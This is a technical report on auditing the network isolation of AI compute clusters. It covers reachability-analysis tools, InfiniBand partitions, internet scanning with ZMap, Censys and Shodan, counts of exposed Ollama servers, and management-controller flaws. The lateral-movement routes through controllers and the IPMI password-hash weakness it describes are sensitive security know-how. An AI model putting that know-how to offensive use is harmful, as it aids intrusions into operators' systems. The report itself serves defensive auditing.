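Cloud companies define how their virtual networks behave, so they can write the rules down exactly. Amazon Web Services (AWS) built a tool called Tiros that uses such rules. Backes, Bayless and colleagues describe its three inputs in *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*. The first is a specification of how each kind of component behaves, including, for example, the order in which a firewall applies its rules. The second is a snapshot of the customer's machines, networks and settings. The third is a query, such as whether any machine accepts remote logins from the public internet.

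Tiros combines the three into a logical formula and gives it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The values are the bits of a packet's header and the links it crosses. If the solver finds such values, they describe a route. If it proves that none exist, the model has no route that matches the query.

The specification can also describe chains of logins. Under one of its rules, machine A can reach machine B if A can log in to B directly or through any series of other machines. A search for packets traveling from A to B would miss these chains, because each login starts a new connection.

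On 10,000 customer networks that Backes and colleagues sampled in December 2018, the faster solver took a median of 1.4 seconds and a maximum of 2.6 seconds. Speed depended on the network's layout as well as its size. In artificial tests, that solver could usually handle 100,000 virtual machines, but it took almost an hour on a network of 10,000 with a vast number of distinct paths. Another solver finished the same network in 81 seconds. The paper doesn't report how many exposures Tiros found in customers' networks. According to the paper, AWS used the tool to produce evidence for audits under the payment card industry's security standard, and offered six of its checks to customers through the Amazon Inspector service.

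Tiros's model is also the basis of a newer AWS service, VPC Reachability Analyzer, according to *Debugging network reachability with blocked paths*. The customer chooses a source and a destination, and the service either lists each hop between them or identifies the component that blocks the path (AWS, *What is Reachability Analyzer?*). The service doesn't support firewall rules based on lists of domain names, or rules written for Suricata, a program that inspects packet contents (AWS, *How Reachability Analyzer works*). An auditor should therefore list the rule types in use before relying on a result.

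Microsoft's Azure cloud has too many routers for engineers to trace every path at once, so Microsoft gives each router in a data center a fixed role for certain ranges of addresses. A tool called SecGuru checks that each router's settings match its role. Because the data centers have a regular layout, engineers can prove that if every router fulfills its role, the network as a whole behaves correctly. The checks cover hundreds of thousands of routers and trillions of paths, and take minutes. They have found configuration mistakes, software bugs, faulty hardware and errors that engineers introduced while fixing something else.

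*Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) reports that Azure had used SecGuru to check filtering rules since 2013 and had added a second tool, RCDC, to check forwarding tables. Neither tool needs a snapshot of the whole network, so the checks can run in parallel. The approach would probably suit AI clusters, which also tend to repeat the same layout many times. But the proof covers only the layout that the engineers wrote down, so it would not cover an unrecorded cable from a rack to an office switch, even if every router was in its proper role.

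Microsoft says Azure's network verifier can show whether traffic can pass between a public internet address and a given virtual machine, in either direction.

### Where the model differs from the network

An empty R proves that the model contains no route. The result applies to the real network only if the model matches it, and the two could differ in several ways.

The most obvious gap is a device missing from the inventory. The computation can't find a route through that device because the model has no transfer function for it and no link to it in Γ.

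A tool can also misinterpret the settings of a device that it supports. Brown and colleagues found that most of their errors came from behavior that manufacturers hadn't documented, rather than from the differences between software versions that they had expected to cause trouble. For example, a router's configuration may apply an undefined policy to filter the routes that a neighbor announces. The router might accept every route or none, and the manual doesn't specify which. In an isolated cluster, accepting every route could give the servers a path to the internet that is missing from the tool's model of the network.

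The Batfish team now builds small test networks with the manufacturers' own software and compares their behavior with the model's predictions. This has greatly reduced the model's errors but can't rule them out. Brown and colleagues point out that even a flawed model is useful for finding configuration mistakes. An auditor who wants to prove isolation needs more than that, because a model can find many mistakes and still miss an open route.

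The result also depends on the auditor's choices. The auditor has to specify which links are up and which routes outside networks announce, and an attacker who controls an outside network could announce different routes. By default, Batfish also limits its searches to likely senders and addresses, because engineers complained about pointless warnings, such as those about packets with forged source addresses. An attacker can forge addresses, so an auditor should widen the search. Brown and colleagues describe the packet sets in terms of IPv4. If IPv6, the newer addressing system, is also enabled on the cluster's machines, the auditor has to confirm that the tool covers it.

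Finally, a device may not behave as its configuration file specifies. An administrator may have changed the running settings without saving them, or the device's software may have a bug. *Microsoft reveals network simulator that keeps Azure alive* (The Register, 2017) gives Microsoft's breakdown of two years of Azure outages. Software bugs caused 36 percent, hardware failures 29 percent and configuration bugs 27 percent. A model that assumes every device follows its file could predict at most the outages from configuration bugs and some of the 6 percent caused by human error. The shares may differ for exposures, since an extra route usually causes no outage and so goes unnoticed.

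Microsoft responded by building CrystalNet, which runs the devices' real software on virtual machines. Data Center Knowledge reported that CrystalNet found more than 50 bugs before one migration. It can reproduce software bugs that a model would miss, but not hardware faults.

Auditors can check the computed forwarding tables against tables collected from the running devices. *The only constant in life is change* (Tantsura, 2022) describes Microsoft doing this every day with a simulation of an entire Azure region of 10,000 routers. Any difference means either the model or the device is wrong. The comparison works less well against an attacker who controls a router, because that router could report the expected table while forwarding packets differently. Kazemian and colleagues warn that periodic checks can also miss a problem that appears and disappears between two snapshots.

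### Accelerator fabrics

The 11 networks in the Batfish tests used equipment from companies such as Cisco, Juniper and Arista, and none used InfiniBand. If an accelerator fabric runs on Ethernet, tools like Batfish can at least model the usual methods of dividing it. InfiniBand has its own method, called partitions, which an auditor may have to check separately.

A partition is a group of ports that may communicate. Each port holds a list of partition keys, which show the partitions it belongs to and whether it is a full or limited member. Two ports can exchange ordinary traffic if they share a partition and at least one is a full member. The auditor can therefore compute reachability by comparing the lists for every pair of ports. The illustrative cluster has 8,000 fabric ports and therefore about 32 million pairs, which a computer can check quickly.

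The usual mistake is to create a new partition for an isolated cluster but leave the cluster's ports in the default partition, which they share with everything else on the fabric. If any other machine on the fabric has internet access, it becomes a possible route from the internet to the cluster.

From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 companies that rent out AI chips. On one cluster, the provider had set up a new partition but left the default one active, and had also misconfigured the key that protects the fabric's directory. The testers could see 532 names of machines and other endpoints, some of which belonged to other customers. They stopped there, so the test does not show whether data could also have passed.

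On another cluster, the testers' machines were full members of both their own partition and the default one. The testers could find 80 machines on the fabric, but a basic connection test between their own four machines failed. An auditor could not have predicted that failure from the partition lists alone, and so should treat the lists as a description of what the fabric is meant to allow and test some pairs of machines.

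The provider of that second cluster had also not set a management key, which would have stopped an ordinary machine from changing the fabric's configuration. It told the testers that it had handed the machines over in a rush, before finishing the setup. Without this key, an intruder on one server might be able to rewrite the partitions, so routes computed from earlier partition lists would be weak evidence of what the intruder could reach. Auditors should check who can change the partitions as well as which connections they allow.

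### Rented clusters

A company that rents its cluster can compute routes only through the parts whose settings it can see. The provider usually controls the switches, the fabric's subnet manager, the management network and often the storage, and it may share some of these among customers. Even with a perfect model of its own servers and firewalls, the company could be unable to determine whether another customer's server, with an ordinary internet connection, can reach the same storage system.

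Nanos and colleagues faced the same limit. Their software tests only what is visible from a customer's machine, so they interviewed providers and customers about the rest. They still found management controllers open to customers, front-end networks with no division between tenants, and storage systems that failed to enforce access rules. They don't report a count for each problem, and they chose which providers to test, so we can't calculate a failure rate from their findings. The clusters were also ordinary rentals, and none of the providers had promised an air gap.

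One of the testers' cases would have passed a network analysis. A provider gave each customer a dashboard for monitoring its own machines. All the dashboards drew on one shared database, and the access token behind the testers' dashboard could read every customer's records, including those of banks and a national intelligence agency. The dashboard was supposed to connect to the database, but its token allowed too much access, and a token's permissions don't appear in packet headers or routing tables.

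On another cluster, the provider could use its own key to get administrator access to every machine without entering a password. To know who could use that key, a customer would have to include the provider's offices and staff laptops in its network model, but the customer can't inspect them.

The tools that AWS and Microsoft offer help with only part of this. They analyze the settings a customer has chosen and rely on the provider's account of how its equipment responds to them. The customer has to trust the provider about the equipment itself or negotiate for evidence, such as the fabric's partition lists and the results of the provider's reachability checks. According to Nanos and colleagues, leading AI labs reduce the problem by renting whole machines with no shared software layer, and generally allow the provider only read access to them.

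## Scanning the cluster from the internet

A reachability analysis predicts which packets can get into a cluster. In an external scan, engineers test that prediction by sending connection requests from a machine on the internet and recording which requests get a response. The requests pass through the real devices, so a scan can reveal routes that a model built from configuration files would miss. But the scan doesn't test outbound connections.

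Auditors first get written permission from the organization and from any cloud provider or carrier whose equipment they will scan. They also start slowly, because even valid requests can cause problems. Censys, a company that scans the whole internet and sells access to the results, once sent requests that followed the protocol but triggered a bug in some Juniper routers. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) report in *Censys* that the company halted those scans while Juniper tested a patch.

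### Listing the addresses and names

Public registries show which organization holds each block of internet addresses, and cloud accounts show which addresses the organization rents. Neither list is likely to be complete. Durumeric and colleagues write that large companies often have dozens of cloud providers and hundreds of thousands of internet-facing machines and services, and struggle to find out who owns a new machine or service.

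Auditors need domain names as well as addresses, because most web services answer only requests that include the right name. A gateway may serve a hundred websites from one address, and it uses the name in each request to choose the site. An auditor who scans only addresses could therefore reach an AI gateway and see only an error page. Names are fairly easy to collect, because companies that issue website certificates record them in public logs. Auditors can search these logs for names that the organization has forgotten.

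Some routes into the cluster use addresses that belong to someone else. A cellular modem in a console server gets its address from the mobile carrier, and a storage vendor's support line may use one of the vendor's. A search under the operator's name will miss these addresses, so auditors have to get them from the inventory and the carriers' invoices. Carriers often put many modems behind one shared address. A scan of that address reaches the carrier's equipment instead of the modem, so the auditor has to examine the modem itself.

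### Reading the replies

Most internet services use a protocol called TCP, in which the two sides exchange three short packets before they send any data. The scanner sends the first packet, called a probe, to one port number at one address, and classifies what comes back.

| Reply | Label | Possible meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Open | A service is listening, or a firewall is answering on behalf of the machines behind it |
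| Refusal | Closed | The probe reached a machine that has no service on that port number, or a firewall refused it |
| None | Silent | There is no machine, a firewall dropped the probe, or the probe or its reply got lost |

Closed ports matter on an isolated cluster, although auditors of ordinary networks usually ignore them. A refusal from one of the servers means that packets can travel from the internet to the server and back. The port is closed only because no service is listening on it, and an engineer could start one at any time.

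An open port also needs checking, because some devices accept connections on every port number whether or not a service is running there. In a test scan, Durumeric and colleagues found that only 0.2 percent of the responding machines showed nearly identical fake services on more than 20 port numbers, but these fakes outnumbered the real services.

The scanner has to exchange data with a real service to identify it, because the port number is a poor guide. Fewer than 3 percent of unencrypted web services use port 80, the standard one. Censys's scanner first waits to see whether the server sends a greeting. If not, the scanner tries the usual protocol for that port number and then other common ones. Even a wrong guess can identify the service. For example, if a server answers a web request with an error message in the format of a mail server, it is a mail server. The scanner then repeats the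 process over an encrypted connection.

Finally, the auditor identifies the service's owner and checks the service against the list of approved routes. Inside an organization, the inventory and the address translation table at the network boundary should show which machine answered. A login page for a management controller would be among the most urgent findings.

Tracing is much harder for outsiders, but Durumeric and colleagues describe a success from the water industry. In October 2024, Censys found water systems in 268 US towns and cities with control screens that anyone could operate without a password. The Environmental Protection Agency worked with the utilities to take more than 97 percent of the screens off the internet.

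### How long a scan takes

Suppose the organization has a block of 4,096 IPv4 addresses. Testing every port number at every address takes

4,096 × 65,535 ≈ 268 million probes.

At 10,000 probes a second, the scan would take about 7.5 hours. Sending every probe twice from three places at once would take 15 hours, which is still practical for a weekly test. Services that use UDP, a simpler protocol with no opening exchange, have their own 65,535 port numbers and need a separate scan.

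*How quickly can we scan the entire Internet* (2013) reports that nmap, the standard tool, would need more than 100 days to send two probes to every IPv4 address. Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013) introduced ZMap, a much faster scanner that can test one port at every public IPv4 address in under 45 minutes from an ordinary computer, sending roughly 1.4 million probes a second.

A conventional scanner records each probe it sends and waits for the reply, so it spends much of its time on addresses that never answer. ZMap is stateless, meaning it keeps no record of individual probes. It also bypasses the operating system's networking software, which would otherwise track every connection.

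ZMap visits every address exactly once without recording which ones it has already scanned. To get the next address, it treats the current one as a number, multiplies it by a fixed multiplier, divides by a prime and keeps the remainder. With the prime 7 and the multiplier 3, the sequence is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again, so each number from 1 to 6 appears once. ZMap uses a prime slightly larger than 2³², the number of possible IPv4 addresses. It has to store only its starting address and its current one, and the scrambled order keeps it from flooding any one network.

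To recognize replies, ZMap computes a code from the target's address and a secret key and puts it in each probe. TCP requires a reply to contain the code plus one. ZMap recomputes the code from the address on the reply and discards anything that doesn't match.

However, ZMap can't distinguish a lost packet from an address with nothing there, so it can't identify which probes to resend. Missed addresses matter little to a researcher measuring what share of the world's websites use encryption, but an auditor is looking for a single reachable address. With only 4,096 addresses to cover, the auditor has time to use a slower scanner that keeps records and retries. Many commercial services still use the fast method. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Years of ZMap*, count more than a dozen security companies with products built on ZMap.

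No scanner is fast enough to search IPv6 in this way. An IPv6 address has 128 bits, and a single subnet usually contains 2⁶⁴ addresses. At a million probes a second, testing one port at each address in a subnet would take more than 584,000 years. Scanners therefore need to know the addresses in advance. Censys, for example, mostly looks up known domain names and scans the IPv6 addresses they lead to. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) reports 46.8 million scans that arrived at servers in 42 places in August 2026. Only 8 percent came over IPv6, and those scans came because the servers' addresses were on a public list of time servers.

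An operator can't rely on the size of the IPv6 address space to hide a machine, since addresses leak through such lists, domain records and logs. Servers with private IPv4 addresses may also have public IPv6 ones, because IPv6 networks usually don't use address translation. Auditors can get the addresses from the cluster's routers and switches. If each of the illustrative cluster's 11,000 server ports had one IPv6 address, scanning every port number on every address would take about 20 hours at 10,000 probes a second.

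### Censys, Shodan and other search engines

Auditors can also look the cluster up without sending it any packets. Shodan (launched in 2009) and Censys (2015) scan the internet continuously and keep searchable records of what they find. A search can show a service that was open last month and has since closed, which a new scan would miss.

Censys tests about 200 port numbers at every IPv4 address each day and 300 on the large cloud networks. A slower scan of all port numbers takes nine months, and meanwhile software predicts where other services are likely to be. Censys checks each known service daily and deletes it from the current records if it hasn't responded for 72 hours.

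To estimate how much this misses, Durumeric and colleagues scanned a random 0.1 percent of all combinations of address and port number, and checked how many of the services they found were in Censys's records. Censys had 98 percent of the services on the ten most popular ports but only 62 percent of those across all ports. An engineer may have opened remote login on an uncommon port such as 31816 for convenience, and a search that finds nothing is weak evidence against that.

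The engines also differ in how quickly they detect new services. When the Censys team put 100 decoy servers online in September 2024, Censys found the services after 12.3 hours on average and Shodan after 76.5. Both would probably miss a service exposed by a firewall rule that is in place for only an hour.

Old records cause the opposite error, showing services that are no longer running. In the same paper's comparison, 92 percent of Censys's records matched a service that was still running, compared with 68 percent for Shodan and, among Chinese engines, 20 percent for Fofa and 10 percent for ZoomEye. Durumeric and colleagues work for Censys, so they were rating their own product, but they publish their method and the gaps are large.

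Censys had also excluded the addresses of 39 organizations at their request, and other organizations block its scanners. These organizations would have few or no records in Censys, even if they exposed many services.

Outsiders can search the same records. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (2024) found that 59,725 of the 79,664 servers that Shodan listed for Redis, a common database program, gave out information without a login. An attacker could compile a list of such servers without sending any of them a packet.

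### Why a scan can miss an open service

How much a scan finds depends on its vantage point, the network location it starts from. *On the Origin of Scanning* (Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues, 2020) reports three rounds of scans of all of IPv4 in late 2019, looking for unencrypted websites, encrypted websites and the remote-login service SSH. The same scans ran at the same time from universities in five countries and from Censys, with a commercial cloud provider added for one round. The paper compares each vantage point's results with the set of all machines that answered at least one vantage point.

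| Service | Average share that one vantage point missed |
|---|---|
| Unencrypted websites | 1.6–8.4% |
| Encrypted websites | 1.5–4.6% |
| SSH | 8.3–18.2% |

About half of the misses were temporary, meaning the same machine answered the same vantage point in another round. Lost packets were one cause. Sending a second probe immediately helped little, because when at least one of the two probes was lost, both were lost more than 93 percent of the time. Wan and colleagues recommend waiting between probes or scanning from two or three places.

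Scanning from a second place reduces misses. For unencrypted websites, a single probe from one place missed a median of 4.5 percent. Two places together missed 1.7 percent, and three missed 0.9 percent. The second place helped less than it would have if misses at different places were unrelated, in which case two places together would have missed only 0.2 percent (4.5 percent of 4.5 percent).

Other misses come from networks that block scanners. Ruhr University Bochum's network answered probes from every vantage point for the first two hours of one scan, then blocked all of them except a Stanford scanner that spread its probes over 64 addresses. Alibaba's cloud detected SSH scans partway through and closed every later connection. A cluster's operator can prevent this by exempting the auditor's addresses from automatic blocking. The exemption must leave the ordinary firewall rules in force,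 or the scan will find routes that nobody else could use.

Some networks accept connections only from certain countries. About 2 percent of Australia's unencrypted web servers responded only to the scanner in Australia, and more than 100 American networks, many of them small financial, healthcare and utility companies, were entirely unreachable from Brazil.

A cluster's firewall may be much more selective than that. It might accept connections from the cooling manufacturer's support office and drop all others. A scan from anywhere else would then get no reply, although an intruder in the support office could get in. Wan and colleagues' percentages don't include machines like this one, which would not have answered any of their scanners. Scans could therefore miss a cluster's services at much higher rates than theirs. Reachability analysis handles this case better because it starts with every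 possible sender. Auditors can also take the list of permitted senders from the firewall's rules and repeat the scan from those networks, with their owners' consent.

Other services reply only if the first message is right. A UDP service may ignore anything that doesn't follow its protocol, and some remote-access programs answer only a message that proves the sender has a valid key, which a scanner can't practically guess. A server's operating system can list the programs waiting for connections, so auditors should compare that list with the scan results and investigate anything the scan didn't find.

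*Calcium Vulnerability Scanner (CVS)* (2019) notes that port scanning is useless for most machines behind address translation. If the device at the network boundary forwards a port to a machine inside, the scan shows an open port at that device's address but not which machine answered. An AI gateway on port 443 looks like a single web server even if it passes requests to 1,000 machines. The auditor has to use the gateway's settings to trace where those requests go.

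### Five counts of exposed Ollama servers

Ollama is a free program for running language models on your own computer. Several teams have counted the copies that anyone can reach from the internet, and comparing their counts is a useful test of how far scans agree. Cisco, the network equipment maker, used Shodan, and so did the newsletter post *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026). Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used Fofa in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) used one day of the company's records, while SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* used 293 days of scanning with Censys.

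| Source | Date | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Fofa's records of Ollama | 155,423 |
| Cisco | 2025 | Shodan's records on Ollama's usual port number | 1,139 |
| Censys | September 2025 | One day, all port numbers, without suspected decoys | about 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS | January 2026 | Every host seen over 293 days | 175,108 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Shodan's records with the product label "Ollama" | over 25,000 |

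The largest result is more than 150 times the smallest, mostly because the teams counted different things.

SentinelLABS counted every host that appeared over almost ten months, and saw 36 percent of them only once. Many were on home and telecom networks, where a machine's address can change, so some machines were probably counted more than once. The scans produced 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day. If they recorded each host about once a day, the number online at any moment was close to the 21,100 that Censys found in its one-day snapshot before it removed any hosts from its count.

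More than half of these hosts were on one Amazon network, and over 70 percent of the hosts on that network ran 49 or more different services. Honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers) often run that many, which is rare for real servers. Censys therefore removed every host with more than 45 services, which cut the count in half, to about 10,600. A count that skips this step may consist largely of honeypots.

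Cisco searched only for records on port 11434, Ollama's default, that contained the word "Ollama". Censys found that over 25 percent of Ollama servers used other ports, but that still leaves nearly 8,000 on the default one, about seven times Cisco's result. Gaps in Shodan's records probably account for much of the remaining difference. Cisco lists Shodan's coverage, hidden service labels and unusual port numbers as limits of its method.

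The newsletter post compares its count of 25,000 servers with Cisco's 1,139 and reports a 22-fold increase using the same query. But the two published queries differ, because one searched for a port number and a keyword, and the other for a product label that Shodan assigns by its own rules. The number of servers may well have grown, but these two figures can't show by how much.

Fofa's count of 155,423 is the hardest to explain. In the Censys team's comparison, 20 percent of Fofa's records were current and 65 percent were unique. Applying both rates to Fofa's count gives about 20,000, which is close to Censys's one-day figure before it removed the decoys. But when Hou and colleagues sent requests to a sample of 384 of the Ollama services, 309 (80 percent) responded, far more than the 20 percent rate would predict. Duplicates and honeypots may explain the rest of the difference between the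 Fofa and Censys counts.

A reachable server isn't necessarily running a model. Only about 1,500 of the 10,600 hosts Censys found answered a prompt, and only 214 of the 1,139 Cisco found did. An auditor would still treat every reachable server as an exposure, because an outsider may be able to load a model onto an idle server or delete what is already there.

These are mostly ordinary deployments by hobbyists, small companies and cloud customers, and they do not show how exposed frontier AI clusters are. About 87 percent of the running models that Censys measured took up 10 gigabytes or less, and only 0.35 percent took up more than 100. RAND put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes. It is also hard to learn who runs these deployments. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16 to 19 percent of its hosts, and according to the newsletter post, a rented server looks the same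 from outside whether it runs a student's project or processes a regulated company's customer data.

### Defaults that assume a trusted network

*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) argues that much of this exposure results from software design as well as carelessness. Developers of AI software often assume that everyone on the network may use the program, and leave it to the operator to keep strangers off the network. If the operator doesn't, nothing in the program stops strangers from using it.

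Hou and colleagues write that Ollama is open to the public by default, but according to SentinelLABS and to Hammouchi and Lenzini, it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on until an operator changes one setting. Ollama's documentation gives that setting as the way to share the program with other users, but changing it opens Ollama on every network the server is attached to. In the illustrative cluster, an engineer who changed it to share a model with colleagues on the front-end network would also make the model available on the storage network. If either network had a route from the internet, outsiders could use the model too.

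The Ray framework, whose users lost computing time to cryptocurrency miners according to RAND, follows the same pattern. Its dashboard has no login by design, and its developers assume in the documentation that a firewall around the cluster will keep outsiders away.

As evidence of the scale, Hammouchi and Lenzini cite Hou and colleagues' study of 320,102 publicly reachable services across 15 AI frameworks. Hou and colleagues took this total from Fofa on April 20, 2025 and did not scan the internet themselves. Almost half of the total is the 155,423 Ollama records. It also includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks and 4,526 services built with FastAPI, both of which have many uses besides language models.

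Some of the 320,102 services required a login. Hou and colleagues tested samples from 13 of the frameworks. About 80 percent of the Ollama services responded to requests without a login, compared with only 2 of 381 for Open WebUI, a chat interface, and 1 of 188 for Ray Serve, the part of Ray that serves models. Scaling up the samples gives an estimate of about 133,000 services that would respond without a login, 94 percent of them Ollama. Ray's dashboard is a separate service, so the Ray Serve result is weak evidence about whether the dashboard requires a login.

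Ray and similar programs commonly run inside clusters, behind a firewall. An external scan of a well-isolated cluster won't detect them, but auditors should list them anyway, because if a mistaken firewall change later exposes the dashboard, outsiders could run programs on the cluster without a password.

The operator might have only a few hours to notice the mistake. From May to July 2026, Hammouchi and Lenzini ran a honeypot that imitated Ollama and other AI services on a single server. The first probes arrived within hours, although nobody had advertised the address, and the server received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses over eight weeks. Three of them sent 601 requests containing a program that searches a server for passwords and cloud keys. On a real server, the reply to the incoming request would have contained whatever the program found, so a firewall that blocked only connections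 started from inside the network would not have stopped it.

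## Checking management controllers and their separate network

A scan from the internet finds only the management controllers that outsiders can reach. Most controllers are on an internal management network, where an intruder may be able to take over many servers at once. Auditors therefore need to check the controllers, the network that connects them and every way into that network.

### What a controller can do

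A management controller has its own processor, memory, operating system and network address. Guo and Tomlinson write that administrators use it to monitor, restart and troubleshoot a server remotely. It can also install firmware, change the hardware's startup settings, and control what the server boots from. Most controllers offer a remote console, which lets an administrator see the server's screen and use its keyboard and mouse over the network.

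The controller runs on standby power, so it works whenever the server is plugged in. The security researcher HD Moore explains in *Lights Out* (2026) that it starts before the server does and keeps running after the server shuts down. A server that looks switched off may therefore still be reachable.

Security software on a server can do little about an intruder who has taken over its management controller. The intruder can restart the server with a different operating system, where the original system's passwords, logs and firewall rules don't apply. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities that the company's researchers found in firmware many data center servers use. Once they controlled the management controller, the researchers used its console to change the server's boot settings and got into the operating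 system without a password. They also showed that they could turn off Secure Boot, which is supposed to stop a server from starting unsigned software.

Disk encryption protects data from someone who boots another system, but some controllers can also read the server's memory, which holds the encryption keys while the server runs. Moore cites a 2019 case in which researchers helped a NotPetya victim by using an HPE controller to recover the keys from a server the malware had locked. An intruder who took over the controller would have the same access.

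### How the management network becomes a route

A controller with a dedicated physical port has its own cable and switch port. Many controllers can instead share one of the server's ordinary ports, in which case firewall rules written for the server also determine who can reach the controller. The choice is usually a setting, and Moore notes that an administrator can change it with one command on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco machines.

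Some controller models switch automatically to the shared port if they detect no cable in the dedicated one. In the illustrative cluster, a technician who accidentally unplugged a management cable could move that server's controller onto the front-end network, although every drawing would still show it on the management network.

People also connect the management network to other networks. An administrator's workstation may have one cable to the office network and another to the management network, or may reach the management network through remote-access software. A console server may have its own telephone or cellular line, which the inventory should have found. Moore counted 6,345 console servers that responded to requests from the internet.

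The least obvious path into the management network starts inside a server. Each server has an internal channel to its own controller, and on many models anyone with administrator rights on the server can use the channel to manage the controller without logging in to it. An intruder who has taken over a server can therefore take over its controller, then try to reach other controllers on the management network, each of which controls another server.

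Suppose a company runs an isolated cluster and a customer-facing one on the same management network, with no router connecting their other networks. An intruder could still enter a customer-facing server, pass through its controller to a controller in the isolated cluster, and take over the server that controller manages. A reachability analysis would miss this route unless the engineers' network model included a link between every server and its controller.

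How far the intruder gets depends partly on how the operator divides the management network. If all 1,000 controllers in the illustrative cluster can communicate with each other, one compromised controller can reach the other 999. Splitting them into 25 groups of 40 reduces that number to 39. Moore recommends giving each controller its own virtual network where possible, which reduces it to zero. The administrators' management station must still reach all 1,000 controllers, so an intruder who takes over that station gains access to every one. The division also depends on switch settings, which an administrator can change.

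### Exposed controllers and known flaws

Two surveys published in the summer of 2026 counted management controllers reachable from the internet. Moore collected 170,869 addresses from Shodan and got replies from 126,151. He classified 83,659 as management controllers and 27,796 as honeypots. The security company Lava also used Shodan and counted 36,872 controllers, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026).

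The surveys agree more closely than these totals suggest. Lava's count appears to cover only controllers that answered over IPMI, an older management protocol, while Moore also counted those that answered only through other services, such as a web login page.

| | Moore | Lava, in Help Net Security |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that answered over IPMI | 40,634 | 36,872 |
| Machines that gave out password material before login | 24,129 | 24,650 |

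The second row concerns a flaw in IPMI's login procedure that researchers published in 2013. The controller sends a code computed from the account's password before the visitor has proved their identity. An attacker can then test guesses against the code on another computer without triggering failed-login alarms. The specification requires this behavior, so a firmware update can't remove it without breaking the protocol. As BTW Media points out, Lava measured how common an old flaw still is and did not discover a new one.

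Both surveys started from Shodan's records, so their agreement can't show how many controllers Shodan missed. TechSpot, reporting on Moore's work, gives a similar total of more than 86,000 exposed controllers but says as many as 75,000 have the password flaw. That is about three times what either survey measured, so the surveys' lower figures are more credible.

Moore also cites a 2013 census that found about 100,000 exposed controllers. The methods differ, so it is unclear whether the number has really fallen since then.

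Little of this evidence comes from AI hardware. Lava's researchers tested two controllers at a US company that rents out GPU servers, under a company policy that permits such tests. They recovered both passwords, and each matched the manufacturer's factory format. They stopped there and reported the problem the same day, and the company closed the exposure. Two controllers at one company are too few to estimate a rate for the industry.

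Moore's tests give auditors little reason to assume that operators secure a controller better when it is inside a corporate network. He ran the same tests on 130,430 internal controllers as in his internet scan. With the flaws he had newly found, an intruder could take over 29.2 percent of the internal devices without a password, compared with 22.9 percent of those on the internet. The internal sample has no honeypots, and if we remove the 27,796 in the internet scan, the internet rate rises to about 29 percent. The password flaw was still far more common inside, at 47 percent of devices. Moore does not present the internal sample as random, and it doesn't describe AI clusters in particular.

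#### The AMI MegaRAC flaw

Many server manufacturers use MegaRAC, controller firmware from AMI. On March 11, 2025, the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2024-54085, that lets someone who can reach the controller bypass its login. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* lists the flaw's severity as 10.0, the highest possible score.

On June 25 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first controller flaw in the catalog, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The deadline to apply the manufacturers' fixes, or to stop using the product if there were none, was July 16, according to the official record, NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*.

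CISA's notice confirms that attackers used the flaw but doesn't identify the victims or describe how the attackers reached the controllers. So we don't know whether any victims had a separate management network, or whether one would have stopped the attack.

#### The US directive on management interfaces

In June 2023 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to take management interfaces off the public internet. The order, *BOD 23-02*, covers routers, switches, firewalls and similar equipment as well as server management controllers. After an exposed interface is discovered, the agency has 14 days either to make it reachable only from an internal network, preferably an isolated management network, or to put a separate access-control system in front of it. CISA prefers the second option. The directive doesn't apply to national security systems.

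CISA scans for exposed interfaces and must report each year on compliance to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the White House budget office, but those reports do not appear to be public. The best outside evidence is from Censys (2023), which examined the internet-facing systems of more than 50 federal bodies in the month the directive was issued. The Record reported that Censys found hundreds of exposed devices, including routers, firewalls and remote server management equipment, and Security Affairs noted that some were console servers. CISA told The Record that it was helping agencies fix such problems. Censys's count is a rough baseline, taken too early to show whether the directive worked.

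A cluster meant to be isolated could comply with the directive and still have a route to the internet, because the first option allows access from an ordinary internal network. The office computers on that network may browse the web.

### Auditing the 1,000 controllers

Auditors can list the controllers from the servers and from the network. Each server's operating system can usually read its controller's network address, hardware address and port mode, and the operator can run that query as a job on all 1,000 servers. The management switches and the system that assigns addresses show which controllers are connected to the network. If each server also has a data processing unit with its own controller, both lists should have 2,000 entries.

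Suppose the servers report 1,000 controllers but the management switches show only 993. The auditors can search the address tables of every other switch in the building for the missing seven. If three turn up on the front-end network, they are either using a shared port or plugged into the wrong switch. The other four may have failed or lost their cables, and someone has to inspect them in person. A controller may use different hardware addresses for its dedicated and shared ports, so the auditors should search for both.

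The server-side query works only if the internal channel is open. Moore recommends closing that channel because it needs no login, so an auditor who finds it closed on all 1,000 servers should treat this as a good result and get the same details from the controllers over the management network or from the server labels.

Next, the auditors confirm the port mode of every controller. The correct setting is "dedicated only", since a controller set to choose automatically could pass the check and later switch ports when a cable comes loose. They should also take one server of each model, unplug its management cable and watch whether the controller appears on another network. This is worth repeating after a firmware update, which may restore the factory setting.

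The auditors then try to reach the controllers from every network that should have no access. With five such networks, including the front-end, storage and office networks, testing every TCP port number takes

5 × 1,000 × 65,535 ≈ 328 million probes,

or about nine hours at 10,000 probes a second. IPMI uses UDP and needs its own test. A tester who checked only for IPMI would miss many controllers, since 84,765 of the machines in Moore's internet scan answered over Redfish, a newer web-based protocol, about twice as many as answered over IPMI.

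The auditors should first run the same test from the management network, where every controller should respond. If only 940 of the 1,000 respond, the test doesn't work on the other 60, so getting no response from those 60 on the front-end network is not evidence that they are unreachable from there.

#### Accounts and firmware

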